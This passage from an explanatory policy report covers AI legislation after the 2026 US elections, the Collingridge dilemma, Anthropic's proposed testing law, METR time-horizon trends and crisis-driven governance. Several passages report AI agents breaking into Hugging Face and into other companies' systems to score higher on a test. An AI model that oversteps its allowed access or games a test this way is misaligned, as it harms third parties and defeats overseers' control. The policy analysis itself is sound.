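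Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, takes the more cautious view that AI did not decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. This fits the evidence best, since Trump and his party were unpopular on almost everything and prices worried voters more than AI did. But a political window can open because of what politicians believe about an election, whether or not they are right. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's money less than before.

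### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Any 2026 bill that the lame-duck session doesn't pass will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January. Democrats will then choose which bills reach a vote and who chairs the committees, so Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. They can also hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's signature.

Passing a law is harder. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. The table uses those early estimates and assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill.

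| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 29 |

Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to split because the Democrats who won are a varied group with little consensus on AI. Some will care most about electricity prices or jobs, and others about catastrophic risk. Each group could support a different bill, which is how the policy stream became so crowded in September.

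Some Democrats want to move quickly. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails and that the party cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election. Hashim thinks a stronger bill than Trahan's will probably pass in the first few months of 2027. He expects it to include tough standards, mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and narrower pre-emption.

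Waiting would be risky for the bill's supporters. By 2028, members of both parties will be campaigning, and some may prefer to run on the issue rather than compromise with the other side. The voluntary accord could also weaken the case for a law if the companies meet its first deadlines.

Trump can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law by doing nothing for ten days while Congress is in session. As recently as September, he called the danger a hoax. Hashim expects the defeat to make Trump more willing to sign, because he may blame the advisers who steered him and because AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation. Trump also signed the accord, which acknowledges that its measures may one day belong in law. But he has not publicly promised to sign any such bill.

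Supporters could make AI rules harder to veto by attaching them to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. They could also offer him pre-emption of state AI laws, which his administration has wanted for two years. If they conceded too much, Congress could replace the laws of California and New York with weaker federal rules. With 56 senators, Democrats could block such a trade, but they would need at least 11 Republicans to override a veto.

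## Whether to legislate before or after a disaster

The AI incidents of 2026 did little lasting harm. If the new Congress passes a law on frontier models in 2027, it will probably do so before any AI disaster, without knowing exactly what it has to prevent. If it waits for a disaster, it will know more, but the law will come too late for the victims, and by then AI may be much harder to control.

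### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. A law based on its findings would have done nothing about exhaust fumes or congestion, and by the time those problems were obvious, people had built whole cities around the car.

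Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. In 2022, few legislators could have predicted that AI agents would break into other companies' systems to score higher on a test. Some choices are already hard to reverse, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

### The case for waiting

A law passed before a disaster may target the wrong danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has seen this happen with its own safety policy. He writes that if Anthropic fixes a list of requirements for future models, those that matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of its compliance work (an impression, not a measurement), while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Anthropic can rewrite its policy within weeks, but a legislature usually cannot change a law that fast.

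Frazier (2026), a law scholar at the University of Texas, gives an example from the US states in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. Legislators in Utah and Washington want AI companion services to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using an AI tool. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important notices. Frazier complains that many state laws require little checking of whether they work and have no expiry date. A useless rule can then stay in force for years. He adds that start-ups dispute the claim that exemptions for small companies spare them the cost of complying.

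Rules can also delay things that would help people. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through US or European approval, according to Amodei, who wants regulators to move faster on treatments that AI helps discover. An approval process for AI models could cause similar delays, and the people who lost out would rarely know it.

### The case for acting early

Waiting for accidents before making rules is a good way to learn when each accident is small. Engineers and governments made cars safer by studying crashes, and no single crash threatened a whole country. An engineered pandemic would do far more harm than a car crash, and people who lost control of a very capable AI system might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

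How long to wait depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose an early law would waste $10 billion because legislators aimed it badly, and waiting two years would avoid that waste. Suppose also that a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and even the badly aimed law would halve that chance. Waiting then adds about one percentage point to the risk over the two years, an expected loss of $10 billion, which equals the amount saved. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, waiting would be better. If it were 5 percent, waiting would cost five times as much as it saved.

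Legislatures are also slow. The European Union took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Meanwhile, the industry that opposes a rule may grow stronger. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 percent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. But growth also creates opponents. In November 2026 the AI industry was far richer than two years earlier, yet it lost nearly every local ballot measure on data centres.

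### How Anthropic changed its mind

In a June 2026 essay that accompanied Anthropic's proposal for a testing law, Amodei tries to say when lawmakers should stop waiting. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might act dangerously on its own, but not what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

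Anthropic therefore backed only transparency laws in 2025. These would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report critical incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write rules for the most serious risks. The company helped pass the California and New York laws that year, and a similar one in Illinois in early 2026.

Amodei changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws. He took it as proof that frontier models now matter to national security, and he expected that biological risks might soon follow. He now compares such models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration.

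Anthropic's proposed law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would have to test each model for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The evaluator could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. To prevent abuse, the blocking power would apply only to the four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

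Amodei thinks AI may eventually need much stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear material, but he wants to wait until the danger is clearer before writing them.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Amodei's proposed power to block releases would not have stopped that test, and by November he also wanted the government to be able to halt internal training runs and limit how fast companies use new models to build better ones. People who favor waiting can argue from this example that a law passed in June would have had a large gap within weeks, while people who favor legislating early can argue that a law that waited for the evidence would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

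Axios predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of using the proposal to lock in its own dominance. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks had again called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that suit it. Fortune (2026) also reported that Amodei had that month described a false choice between regulation that concentrates power and spreading AI as widely as possible, including through open models. The proposal would exempt small companies, but Anthropic would have helped to design the tests that its future competitors must pass.

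Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues that governments worldwide must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. The Hugging Face break-in supports his case for restricting development.

### What a delay means in doublings

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, at which the model should succeed half the time. The time horizon is not how long the model can work on its own.

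If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every *T* months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) while a bill takes *t* months to pass. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon becomes 8 times longer in one year and 64 times longer in two. Systems that could handle four-hour tasks when work on the bill began could handle 32-hour tasks after one year and 256-hour tasks, or more than six working weeks, after two.

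The result depends heavily on which period METR uses to estimate the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three different rates. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

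| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

Four months is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for recent progress. Even at the slowest rate in the table, horizons would have grown about 900-fold between the EU AI Act's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

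These growth rates are more reliable than the task lengths themselves. METR has few precise human times for its longest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

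The rate may not stay constant. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell from four months to two while Congress debated a bill, the next year would bring six doublings instead of three.

### Why task length is not danger

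A time horizon 64 times longer does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, because METR's original tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse when the work is messier. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon.

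Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Task lengths in companies' everyday work look much shorter than those extrapolated from METR's data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolations with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gives tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's figure.

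Even if AI is much less capable than the famous charts suggest, as Naam concludes, its short horizon on real work is not good evidence of safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same summer Naam reached this conclusion. A group of agents that keeps attacking computer systems needs to succeed only once, so it can be dangerous even with a success rate too low for a useful research assistant.

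Danger also depends on how a model behaves and who can use it. OpenAI's Astra is more capable than its predecessor but behaved better in tests. The doubling arithmetic is most useful for estimating how quickly a law's technical details will go out of date. A duty to report incidents may still make sense after six doublings, but a list of specific dangerous abilities probably won't.

### Rules made after crises

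Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States and China are too competitive, and international bodies too weak, for binding global rules on AI to emerge in normal times. A crisis might change that by making inaction too damaging. They study three crises in detail and briefly mention the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

| Crisis | What already existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Binding conventions on nuclear safety |
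| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A new British cybersecurity centre and informal networks of experts | A better-organised British response, but little international change |
| COVID-19 | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers | Little durable international change |

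After the financial crisis, governments mostly gave more power to existing institutions. All the major economies were suffering at once, and regulators understood how a failure at one bank spread to others. WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but no international body had the authority to centralise the response across countries.

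COVID-19 killed far more people than the other crises but led to less change in governance. Governments argued about where the virus came from, distrust of experts became political, and countries competed for vaccines. The size of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to whether good rules will follow. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises lead to better governance when institutions, technical experts and monitoring systems are already in place.

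The paper's cases were chosen for variety, so they cannot show how often this happens. They are also not very encouraging for AI, because finance had experienced regulators and decades of data, whereas AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. If a Chinese or American model caused a disaster, the other country could easily treat it as an attack or, as happened with COVID-19, a reason to assign blame. The paper calls preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" to agreeing on rules in advance.

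Much of that preparation still requires governments to act early, because somebody has to set up and pay for the monitoring before anything goes wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to get formal emergency powers. They also want governments to open direct channels for warnings, which the United States and China have begun to discuss.

### Laws that can change with the technology

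Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Legislators can follow this advice by writing a law whose duties begin only when a model reaches a certain capability. Similarly, bank regulators already score the largest banks on how much damage their failure could cause, and a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

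Anthropic's proposed law depends on computing power and money instead. Both are easier to measure than capability, but a model can become more dangerous without using more of either. A capability test follows the danger more closely if people can agree on the result, but a recent case suggests that agreement will be difficult.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company passes it when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's investigation as showing that Anthropic had already passed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

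Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has passed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. If passing the threshold brought an expensive legal duty, a company would have even more reason to insist that it was still some way from doing so. A regulator would need access to the unredacted evidence and the authority to decide unclear cases.

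Tests can also stop working. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Legislators could apply the duty whenever a developer cannot show that its model is below the threshold, which would be safer but would also cover some harmless models.

Governments can also be given powers before they need them. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance, such as the power to demand data or temporarily restrict an AI system. Courts could review their use. Such powers save time, but a government could abuse them against a company it dislikes or refuse to use them against one it depends on. They may also not cover what happens. The European Commission could already enforce its new AI rules when the details of this summer's incidents came out, but lawyers still disagree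 about whether those rules cover the companies' internal tests.

Frazier favours sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. These make a poorly targeted rule less likely to last, but they also help those who want no rule at all. In 1994, the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An AI company that disliked a temporary law could likewise hope that a divided Congress would fail to renew it.

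Finally, officials can keep a draft ready. In 2016, governments agreed in Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They could move quickly because a US-led draft had existed for years. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar drafts for AI, with a fixed core and parts that governments can adapt to the crisis. An AI draft would need more frequent updates than one on refrigerants. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, a two-year-old draft would describe systems with one sixty-fourth of the current time horizon.

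A ready draft can also make overreaction easier. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials had wanted several of its surveillance powers before the attacks. After an AI disaster, a government could adopt whatever proposal was at hand, such as a ban on all downloadable models or broad police access to people's chatbot conversations, even if it had little to do with the cause.

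Congress gave sixteen of the Patriot Act's provisions an expiry date, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The National Security Agency used one of the other two to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, when the provision was about to expire again, but only after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme in 2013.
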